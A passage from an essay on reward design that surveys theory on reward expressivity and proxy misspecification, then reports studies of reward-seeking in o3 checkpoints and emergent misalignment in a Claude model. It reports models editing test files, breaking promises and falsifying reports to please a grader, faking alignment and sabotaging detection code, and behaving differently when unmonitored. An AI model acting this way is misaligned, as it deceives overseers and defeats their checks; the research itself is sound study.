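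- a set of acceptable policies, which should all tie for the highest total reward;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions.

They proved that for each form there is some task, in some environment, that no Markov reward can express. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, policies that always take the same action in the same state, and an agent that maximizes its expected total reward from a fixed starting state, with later rewards discounted at a fixed rate.

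A small example proves it. An agent passes through a left room and then a right room, and in each it presses button 1 or button 2. Alice wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms and doesn't mind which it presses first. Let L1 and L2 be the rewards for pressing buttons 1 and 2 in the left room, and R1 and R2 the rewards for pressing them in the right room.

| Left, right | Acceptable? | Total reward |
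|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | yes | L1 + R2 |
| 2, 1 | yes | L2 + R1 |
| 1, 1 | no | L1 + R1 |
| 2, 2 | no | L2 + R2 |

If both acceptable policies are optimal, the two buttons must be equally good in each room. Every combination is then equally good, including the two that Alice wanted to exclude. Alice also can't score both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, because each pair's scores add up to L1 + L2 + R1 + R2. Discounting doesn't help, because it only shrinks R1 and R2 by the same factor.

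Alice can easily avoid this problem by picking one acceptable policy and rewarding only that. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that takes one definite action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward. But Alice can't leave the choice among acceptable policies open. Skalse and Abate still think rankings matter more than optimal policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

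Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and the inexpressible share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. So inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases, though a random set of policies is a poor model of what a designer would want.

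The same paper gives an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for single steps, with weights that depend on how often and how early the policy takes each step. A requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in those rewards. Linear programming, a standard method, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. In the two rooms, "1, 2" beats "1, 1" only if R2 is greater than R1, and "2, 1" beats "2, 2" only if R1 is greater than R2, so the algorithm finds that no suitable reward exists.

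The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. However, Alice must know the environment exactly, and the rewards must be free to take any value. If she can use only a finite list of values, such as 0 and 1, designing the reward becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

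### Scoring the whole episode

Outcome training of the kind DeepSeek used for R1-Zero scores a finished attempt. If both rooms occur in one episode, a checker can give a 1 when the two buttons pressed are different. The score is then no longer a sum of separate parts for each room, so the obstacle no longer applies. A language model's earlier output is also in its context, so its choice of the second button can depend on the first.

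The obstacle comes back if the rooms occur in separate episodes. If each episode puts the model in one room at random and ends after a single press, the expected score is the average of one term for the left room and one for the right, so the argument from the table applies again. A company might similarly want its assistant to use either British or American spelling in all its conversations, without caring which. A checker that reads one conversation at a time can enforce British spelling, or consistency within the conversation, but it can't reward agreement between conversations, which a checker that reads them in pairs could do.

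Goals about averages have a similar problem. Suppose a publisher wants a model's articles on a dispute to favor each side half the time. One policy always favors the first side, another always favors the second, and a third picks a side by coin toss for each article. If the checker scores articles one by one, the third policy's expected score is the average of the other two policies' expected scores, so it can never be higher than both.

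Skalse and Abate proved that when a designer has several objectives, a single Markov reward can reproduce the desired ranking of policies only if that ranking follows a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. This excludes most rules that put one objective strictly first, maximize whichever objective is doing worst, or require a minimum on one before improving another.

They also showed that when the discount factor is at least one half, Markov rewards can't in general express a risk-averse version of an existing objective. For instance, someone might prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A whole-episode score can express this preference if the checker takes the square root of the total points, which makes the sure option worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average.

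Scoring whole episodes can make an objective harder to optimize, though. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including logical formulas about the order of events, rewards with a limited memory, and arbitrary functions of the whole trajectory. Some can express everything the simpler ones can, but the researchers suspected that none of the most expressive is practical to optimize in general. Abel and colleagues gave a related reason for studying Markov rewards, that the number of possible histories grows very quickly as episodes get longer. Group-relative training has a similar difficulty because it applies a single advantage to thousands of tokens.

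### What could have happened

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if success depends on what was possible as well as on what the agent did. Their example is an instruction to always be *able* to return to the start. An agent can follow this instruction without ever going back, but it fails if it walks through a door that locks behind it, even if it never planned to return.

They formalized this by letting the reward depend on the environment's transition function, the rule that determines where each action leads. They proved that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way as the modal reward, but that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward doesn't really depend on the environment.

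For a single environment, an ordinary reward can penalize the agent for entering any state from which it cannot return to the start. Listing those states takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and each new environment needs its own list. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in unknown environments. Checking is easier when a program can experiment after the episode. If an agent has edited a database, for example, the program can try to undo the edits and score the episode by whether that worked.

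The theorem doesn't rule out learning modal goals. Skalse and Abate mention existing algorithms for some of them, mostly for avoiding side effects, and they expect modal instructions to be more robust than ordinary ones. If a simulation underestimated the danger, an agent that learned in it to stay away from risky states has some margin for error, unlike one that learned only to stay out of unsafe states.

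This theorem doesn't cover the claim that "the model would have acted the same if nobody had been watching." That claim is also about something that didn't happen, but it concerns what the model would do, while the modal tasks concern what the environment allows. In a simpler and closer example from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. They always get the same total reward, so no reward function can favor one over the other.

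In monitored episodes, a model that always behaves well produces the same outputs with the same probabilities as one that behaves well only when it detects monitoring. Any score computed from such an episode therefore has the same expected value for both models, however intelligent the checker is. Trainers can also score episodes designed to look unmonitored, but this works only to the extent that the disguise fools the model, and it rewards good behavior in each kind of episode separately. To reward a model for behaving the same way in both kinds, a checker would have to compare episodes.

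### Rewarding part of what people value

Economists studied incomplete scores long before language models existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the tests. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

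In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends mainly on the total effort. The employer sees noisy measurements of some results and sets a rate of pay for each. Paying more for one result draws effort away from the others, so a bonus for an easily measured task is less attractive to the employer when the competing tasks are hard to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the first don't distort the second's work.

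*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to such contracts, because AI designers and contract writers both have to translate their intentions into something that can guide behavior. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the AI version of the problem mathematically. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, but a robot's score covers only some of them. People are better off with more of any attribute, but increasing it uses up a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum. The robot keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

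If this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum. If an unscored attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a scored attribute, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose ten units of effort are divided between a measured quality and an unmeasured one. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, so each further unit put into either quality adds less than the one before.

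| Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A robot that starts in the first row and improves only the measured quality does good until the even split, then does harm, and ends up below where it started. The measured quality rises all the way down the table, so the score does not show the decline. Christiano predicted this pattern for measures and the things they stand for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in their own example, a recommendation system whose score covers advertising revenue and engagement quality but leaves out content diversity and community well-being.

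The loss in the table is limited because effort can't go below zero. The paper's main theorem gives a condition for unlimited losses, under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete score eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that some unscored attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of value, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. This condition tends to hold when returns diminish. If the true value in the example were instead the sum of the two efforts, every split would be worth ten, and optimizing the measured quality would not reduce the true value.

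The result also fails if the robot can't change the unscored attributes, because a well-chosen score then rises only when the true value does. In the example, fixing those attributes helps only if some effort was unused at the start. It is generally hard to keep a robot from changing a long list of attributes when some of them are unknown.

Another way to avoid the loss is to revise the score as the robot works. In the first row of the table, a little more effort adds value at a rate of 0.50 per unit on the measured quality and 0.17 on the other. People should score whichever quality currently has the higher rate, and stop or change the score when the rates become equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this improves the outcome at every stage if the robot wastes nothing and the world changes slowly compared with how often people step in. Combining revision with a ban on changing unscored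 attributes leads to the best feasible state, under further assumptions about the shapes of the functions. People need to know the state of the unscored attributes to do any of this, and methods such as debate between AI systems aim to make that easier.

Real training can also differ from the model because it usually stops well before the score reaches its maximum, and because unmeasured qualities don't always compete with measured ones. In R1-Zero, language mixing made one unmeasured quality worse, but another, the habit of checking its work, improved. The theorem applies most directly where both kinds of quality draw on the same limited resource, such as answer length or the time for a task.

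### Mistaking a means for an end

A score can also go wrong by including too much. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses chess as a case where the right reward is obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Players protect the queen because doing so helps them win, so a designer who added points for keeping it would be rewarding a means as if it were an end.

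Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied how much harm this can do. They distinguish a state's reward $r$, which is what the state is worth in itself, from its value $V_*$, which also counts what it leads to if the agent acts optimally from then on. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates the two if, after shifting and rescaling,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

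for some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the proxy rewards means.

Their example has three states. The agent starts in a common state worth 0, and its attempts to leave usually fail. When one succeeds, the agent reaches an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can either stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward and leads back to the common state.

Suppose that an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred and that the goal is worth 100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

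Suppose a designer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the goal, scores it at 5 instead of −1. A full round then earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. Staying there therefore maximizes the score, even though it is the worst policy for what the designer wants. Even a score of 1 would have this effect. Marklund and colleagues proved that, in their example, any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect once the goal's reward is large enough and leaving the common state is hard enough.

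Conflation can easily arise when a reward model learns from human choices. In a common method, people compare short clips of behavior, and the method assumes they judge each clip by the sum of its rewards. But people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people choose in this way between single steps, then with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

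Van Roy describes an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Researchers trained an agent on a reward learned from people's choices between clips. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there, which Van Roy attributes to conflation.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues warn that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition. They expect the problem where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding states are easy to stay in. A math task scored only on its final answer avoids this problem because it gives no credit for intermediate states. Verma's web-form agent, which could collect points for steps without finishing, is more like the ladder example.

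Designers can reward progress more safely by taking the points back when the agent moves on. In the example, they could add 6 points for entering the intermediate state and subtract 6 for leaving it. A full round then earns the same total as before, and staying still loses 1 per step. This kind of adjustment is called potential shaping, and Skalse and Abate list it among the changes to a reward that preserve the ranking of policies.

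This result complicates the narrowing claim, because a score can stay close to what people measure and still be maximized by behavior that no person would want. People with ordinary aims made all the judgments behind the ladder reward, yet standing on a ladder forever may maximize such a reward.

### How much a pass or a fail can convey

A pass-or-fail score has two possible values, so it conveys at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. It conveys less when one result is much more likely than the other, because the likely result is hardly news. If a proportion $p$ of attempts pass, the average information per attempt is

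$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

When only 1% of attempts pass, a pass conveys 6.6 bits, but each failure conveys only 0.014. Group-relative training uses even less information than this, because 92% of groups of eight attempts would contain no pass. A graded score can convey more per attempt, 6.7 bits if it has 101 equally likely levels, which is one reason Wei prefers continuous rewards.

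The answer check gave at most one bit for each of R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million scored attempts, or about two thirds of a megabyte in total. The model has 671 billion parameters, roughly 127,000 for each of those bits. Most of the detail in how R1-Zero reasons must therefore have come from outside the check, mainly from what the base model had learned from its training text.

Selecting among a model's own attempts can still change the model a great deal. Twenty bits can single out one of about a million equally likely candidates. If a model's prior gave some strange goal a weight of one in $2^{100}$, singling it out would take about 100 bits. At a 1% pass rate, that requires at least about 1,200 attempts, and large training runs make millions. The limit therefore makes the prior very important, but it doesn't rule out unusual goals, provided that the goal affects the score and the model sometimes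 acts on it.

A small amount of information can still produce a large change in a model. Coin-flip rewards carry no information about which answers are right, yet training on them changed how Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered. A single bit can also matter a great deal if it determines whether a system maximizes or minimizes something. When two goals always earn the same score, more attempts don't help distinguish them.

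## OpenAI's o3 checkpoints: does training teach a model to follow its grader?

Two goals that always earn the same score in training can still lead to different behavior when a model's beliefs change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this fact to test whether models follow their users and developers or their grader, the researchers' word for a checker. The team was from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI systems. They mainly studied o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They examined four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in a training run.

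### What training might leave behind

Following the grader is one of several goals a model might learn from outcome training. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists the possibilities for Agent-3, a fictional system in the scenario *AI 2027* that does research for the company that built it. Agent-3 is trained mostly through automated scoring, and a written specification describes how it should behave. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to play a prominent part in its behavior. Their estimates add up to more than 100% because a system can have several goals.

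| What Agent-3 ends up pursuing | Kokotajlo | His two colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| the goals in the written specification | 25% | 5%, 40% |
| what the developers intended, even where the specification differs | 15% | 30%, 40% |
| a distorted version of either | 70% | 40%, 50% |
| reward, or whatever would score highly | 50% | 5%, 20% |
| things that went along with reward in training | 50% | 80%, 50% |
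| something else | 50% | 90%, 50% |

As an example of distortion, suppose the specification tells Agent-3 to always be honest, but training mostly rewards finished tasks. Agent-3 might learn a loose idea of honesty that allows misleading statements if they are literally true.

Kokotajlo illustrates the fifth row with a small neural network that learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the corner. "Something else" includes ideas about AI behavior that a model has picked up from science fiction. All three forecasters also gave at least an 80% probability to Agent-3 having different goals in different circumstances, for example following the specification where it is explicit and pursuing reward everywhere else.

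The argument for reward as the goal is that any other goal will sometimes cost the model points. Training will then push the model toward caring about points. Kokotajlo gives several replies:

- These conflicts may be too rare to matter in a training run of finite length.
- Something easier to learn may predict reward perfectly throughout training.
- Human brains also learn by reinforcement, yet few people devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems.
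- Developers could catch such a model by offering it reward for an obvious violation of the specification.
- In situations unlike the training, the model's behavior depends on its prior.

The best-known objection is in AI researcher Alex Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Højmark and colleagues cite it for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward. The update rule works whether or not the model sees its score or knows that one exists. Training may therefore produce reward-seeking, but researchers have to check whether it did.

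### What counts as reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure it as causal sensitivity, meaning how much the model's behavior changes when those beliefs change. The grader can be the checker used in training, the scorer of an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model after release.

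A high score does not by itself make a model a reward-seeker in this sense. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle forever, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. It was not a reward-seeker, because it had no concept of being graded. A model that writes excellent code because it expects the grader to check the code is a reward-seeker, even if it never cheats.

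The definition also covers two different motives. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from modifying it. Either motive makes the model's behavior depend on what it believes about the grader.

Simpler tests can miss reward-seeking. One is to read the model's written reasoning, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often has no clear connection to what it does next. Another is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model goes along with it, but capable models often recognize this as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward it for that. This shows how a reward-seeker can pass the test by guessing what the testers want.

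### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs with further training. They had a language model write sets of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that treated a false claim as true, and then trained the model being studied to predict their text. Each set had about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens. In one set, the false claim was that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line of Python, to for-loops, which take several lines. The documents described what the grader or another party preferred but never how AI models responded, so the model couldn't simply copy a described response.

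Instilling a single belief in a model isn't enough to show whom it is trying to please. If the model starts writing comprehensions after reading that the grader likes them, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have inferred that users like them too, or the documents may just have brought comprehensions to mind. In early experiments, the researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and it used comprehensions. Its behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the test whom it was trying to please.

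The solution was to train two copies of each model on conflicting preferences. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops. The other learns the reverse. A shorter post on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure in its simplest form:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

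Here $f$ is a feature of the output, such as comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is the alternative. $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing party. The first term is how often the model produces $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the other party doesn't. The second is how often it produces $f$ when it believes the opposite. Three imaginary models show how the measure works:

| Model | Comprehensions if the grader wants them | Comprehensions if users want them | Grader gap |
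|---|---|---|---|
| follows the grader | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| follows users | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| likes comprehensions and ignores both | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Both copies read equally about comprehensions and loops, so a general increase in either habit should cancel out.

The researchers used log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, for many comparisons because changes near 0% and 100% look small in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, and a rise from 98% to 99.5% multiplies them by about the same amount.

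The team tested two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They set the grader's preferences against those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and against fictional EU regulations. The regulations served as a control, since a coding model has little reason to follow them.

### Does the gap measure the right thing?

The researchers first tried the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew which party each should favor. On short Python tasks, each copy favored the party it had been trained to please. On comprehensions, the grader-trained copy favored the grader over users by 81 points.

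On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly toward the grader over users, though less than the original model did. The researchers attribute the remaining lean mainly to weak training, because the original already favored the grader and this copy had learned its role least well.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided a more independent test. It had trained two models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions against the three other parties rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the separate impression that the training had affected gpt-oss more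 strongly.

This test assumes that a model that hacks its tests will also be a reward-seeker, though a model could learn to edit test files as a narrow habit, without thinking about a grader. But the documents never mentioned test files, and a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the model switched to whichever code style it thought the grader preferred. Reward hacking can also spread to other misconduct, but these comparisons measured only coding style.

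### The gap grew during o3's training

The o3 run was "capabilities-focused", meaning it aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. For each of the four checkpoints, the researchers made 36 altered copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties, and two directions of conflict. They then scored the style of the code these copies wrote for 14 sets of tasks.

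On average, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at following anyone's stated preferences.

The rise was clear on short Python tasks and a task about promises, but weaker and less certain on a set of ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The dilemmas and longer exercises may provoke less reward-seeking, or the models may recall the documents less often during those tasks.

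The late checkpoint might also have learned the contents of the documents better, or its longer reasoning might have given it more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found that none accounted well for the change.

The next experiment was about honesty instead of code style. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but to get access it must promise a supervisor not to use the tool. The researchers gave one copy of the model documents saying that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They gave the other copy documents with the two preferences swapped.

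| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and it then made the promise and broke it.

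The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. The documents about a grader that rewards completion therefore barely changed its behavior, presumably because it already acted as though finishing the task was what counted. But the documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because honesty comes up often in both.

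The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, Log Falsification, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The early checkpoint's behavior depended only slightly on its beliefs about the grader, while the late checkpoint's depended on them heavily.

### How far the result reaches

All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family. Højmark and colleagues think other runs will probably show something similar, but another company's training could easily differ. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate for the o3 that OpenAI released.

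*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compared an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training with the released model. The prompt included an instruction about which kind of number to output and a hint that the opposite choice would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, so training after the late checkpoint seems to have reduced the tendency or at least hidden it. The late checkpoint ignored the hint when the field was called "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", but it followed a hint written in an obscure programming language, which it had to decode step by step. When the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning, it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

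The instilled beliefs are another source of uncertainty. The researchers adjusted the documents and the training recipe many times before the beliefs reliably affected behavior. If someone found no gap in a new model, they couldn't easily tell whether the model doesn't follow its grader or the training failed to instill the beliefs. Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways. Differences between the documents about each party could make one party more persuasive, although this can't readily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

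Most rates come from a single altered copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, with an earlier recipe and heavily overlapping documents, the final rates differed by at most four points. This spread is small compared with the changes in the honesty experiment.

Finally, the method compares only the parties included in the test. A model that favors its grader over its users might give even more weight to something else, such as the written specification. Most of the tasks were also short, so they provide little evidence about how a model would behave over weeks of independent work.

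### When reward-seeking wins

*Physics of RL*, a post from 2026, offers a mathematical toy model of when reward-seeking should spread. It divides a model's attempts in each training environment into two kinds. In a proportion $p$ of them, the model reasons about what earns reward and acts on it. In the rest, it relies on local skill, meaning habits that help with that particular kind of task. If reward-seeking attempts score $s$ on average and the others score $l$, the expected reward is

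$$E[R] = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

Training makes reward-seeking more common whenever $s$ is greater than $l$. But both kinds of attempt also improve with practice, and at first nearly all the practice goes to local skill because $p$ is tiny. Local skill may therefore catch up before reward-seeking spreads. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a lead and local skill improves slowly, or without a lead if reward-seeking attempts improve fast enough.

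Adding environments can change the outcome because what a model learns on one task can transfer to others. Suppose thinking about the grader on one task makes the model more likely to do so on every other task, but skill at one task doesn't help with the others. Each new environment then pushes the model further toward reward-seeking, while the model still has to learn each task's skills separately.

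A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that reward-seeking attempts always score 0.9 on average. The other attempts start at 0.5 and improve steadily to 0.9 over 50 units of training time. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at the start, the expected reward is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.504. With $N$ identical environments, full transfer of reward-seeking and no transfer of local skill, simple gradient training gives approximately

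$$\frac{dp}{dt} = N p^2 (s-l)$$

as long as $p$ is small. One factor of $p$ appears because the model rarely makes reward-seeking attempts and so rarely learns from them. The other appears because a given push on the log-odds of a rare behavior changes its probability only slightly.

So $1/p$ falls at a rate of $N(s-l)$. The lead $s-l$ averages 0.2 over the 50 units of time, so $1/p$ falls by about $10N$ before local skill catches up.

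| Environments | Reward-seeking share, starting from 1 in 100 | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 990 |
| 5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 950 |
| 9 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 910 |
| 10 | takes over | 1 in 900 |
| 90 | takes over | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | takes over | takes over |

The critical number of environments is about ten for the first starting point and about a hundred for the second. These thresholds are rough because the approximation fails once $p$ is large. A habit that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* reports a similar relationship from its fuller model: plotting the critical number against the starting share on logarithmic axes gives roughly a straight line.

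The post also describes simulations with up to 10,000 different environments, with more transfer between similar ones. More variety still favored reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill.

The post calls its assumptions possibly unrealistic and lists several simplifications:

- Every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and one number describes the tendency in each environment.
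- The effects of transfer from different environments simply add up.
- Getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts at it, or the reverse.
- The model trains on all environments at once, with no progression from easy to hard.

The third assumption seems especially doubtful, because a model that has worked out exactly what a test checks still has to write code that passes it. According to the post, reward-seeking would win more easily if local skill also helped reward-seeking attempts. A commenter objected that if reward-seeking depends on local skill anyway, the model may do better to improve that skill and skip the extra reasoning. Another observed that wide transfer is not special to reward-seeking, since arithmetic also transfers widely.

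The o3 results don't test the model's main prediction, because nobody varied the number of environments. The post proposes varying that number in small models, where researchers could measure the lead, the speed of learning and the transfer directly.

### Does reward have to become the goal?

The o3 study doesn't refute the modest form of Turner's argument, that a model can earn high scores without any concept of reward. The early checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning, yet it attended to its grader much less than the late checkpoint did. In the toy model, too, reward-seeking may lose out even in an unlimited training run, because a model could in principle memorize a good action for every situation it meets.

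But the argument gives little reassurance about large training runs. The late checkpoint had a concept of a grader and followed what it took to be the grader's preferences over those of its developers. This makes some of Kokotajlo's replies look weaker. Conflicts between the grader and the developers may be rare in training, but the model sided with the grader when the researchers created such a conflict. The comparison with people is also weaker if models read about their own training and can reason about it, since most people know little about how their brains reinforce behavior.

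The study can't establish why the late checkpoint followed the grader. In the comments on the number experiment, one person argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid such an obvious trap, because falling for it reveals misbehavior. Another replied that the model might correctly expect no serious consequences, since companies rarely retrain a model from scratch because it cheated on a toy task. They concluded that nobody can currently tell whether this model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training.

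When several motives do equally well in training, the starting mix can determine which one becomes dominant. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's earlier training shapes reinforcement learning, illustrates this in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. In one case, a helpful motive and a harmful one produce identical behavior in training. If the model acts on the helpful motive in 6% of attempts, on the harmful one in 4%, and fails in the rest, both motives have the same advantage, but the helpful one is reinforced more because the model acts on it more often. The ratio between them starts at 1.5 and keeps growing. If the shares are reversed, the harmful motive dominates, and the training scores are the same. Geodesic stresses that this is an illustration and doesn't prove that language models behave this way.

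A concern with scoring has also appeared outside experiments designed to find it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation organization METR judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

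### What a grader-following model would pursue

Following the grader looks like a narrow goal because it concerns the checker itself and because it grew during training that aimed only at ordinary abilities. To that extent, the o3 results fit the narrowing claim.

The behavior this goal leads to is much less narrow. The same late checkpoint mostly broke its promise under one belief and mostly kept it under another. It also changed its code style, including its use of quotation marks, to suit preferences unrelated to whether the code worked. The model kept steering toward what it believed the grader would approve of, even as its honesty and code style changed.

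The beliefs in these experiments were also false, because no grader had rewarded the model for the styles that the documents described. The model's behavior therefore depended on what it believed a grader rewarded, and not only on what graders had actually rewarded. Such a model might behave honestly because it believed its grader rewarded honesty, even if nobody knew how to build a grader that could recognize honesty. It might also pursue an objective that no person would want, if it came to believe that the objective earned reward.

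We think this makes grader-following an open-ended goal, and that it is the strongest support so far for a version of the widening claim. The support is limited because the researchers tested only coding style and a choice between honesty and finishing a task, all of which people ordinarily ask for. Nobody tested whether o3 would follow a grader that rewarded something very strange. And if a model made paperclips to score well with its grader, paperclips would not be its goal, since it should stop making them once it believed the grader rewarded something else.

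## Same reward, different goals: two Anthropic experiments

The o3 study gave trained models new beliefs and measured how their behavior changed. Two earlier experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, give more direct evidence of how much the reward determines a model's goals. In one, researchers kept the scoring the same and changed a line of the prompt. In the other, they rewarded a model for acting on some of what it had read, then observed how it responded to the rest.

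### From passing tests to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a Claude model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. A model could pass the tests for these tasks without solving them. The researchers told the model about these shortcuts, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents it trained on beforehand, and it learned to take them.

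The model then behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests, in ways that no checker had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about appearing to share its developers' aims while hiding other aims. When they had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious actors.

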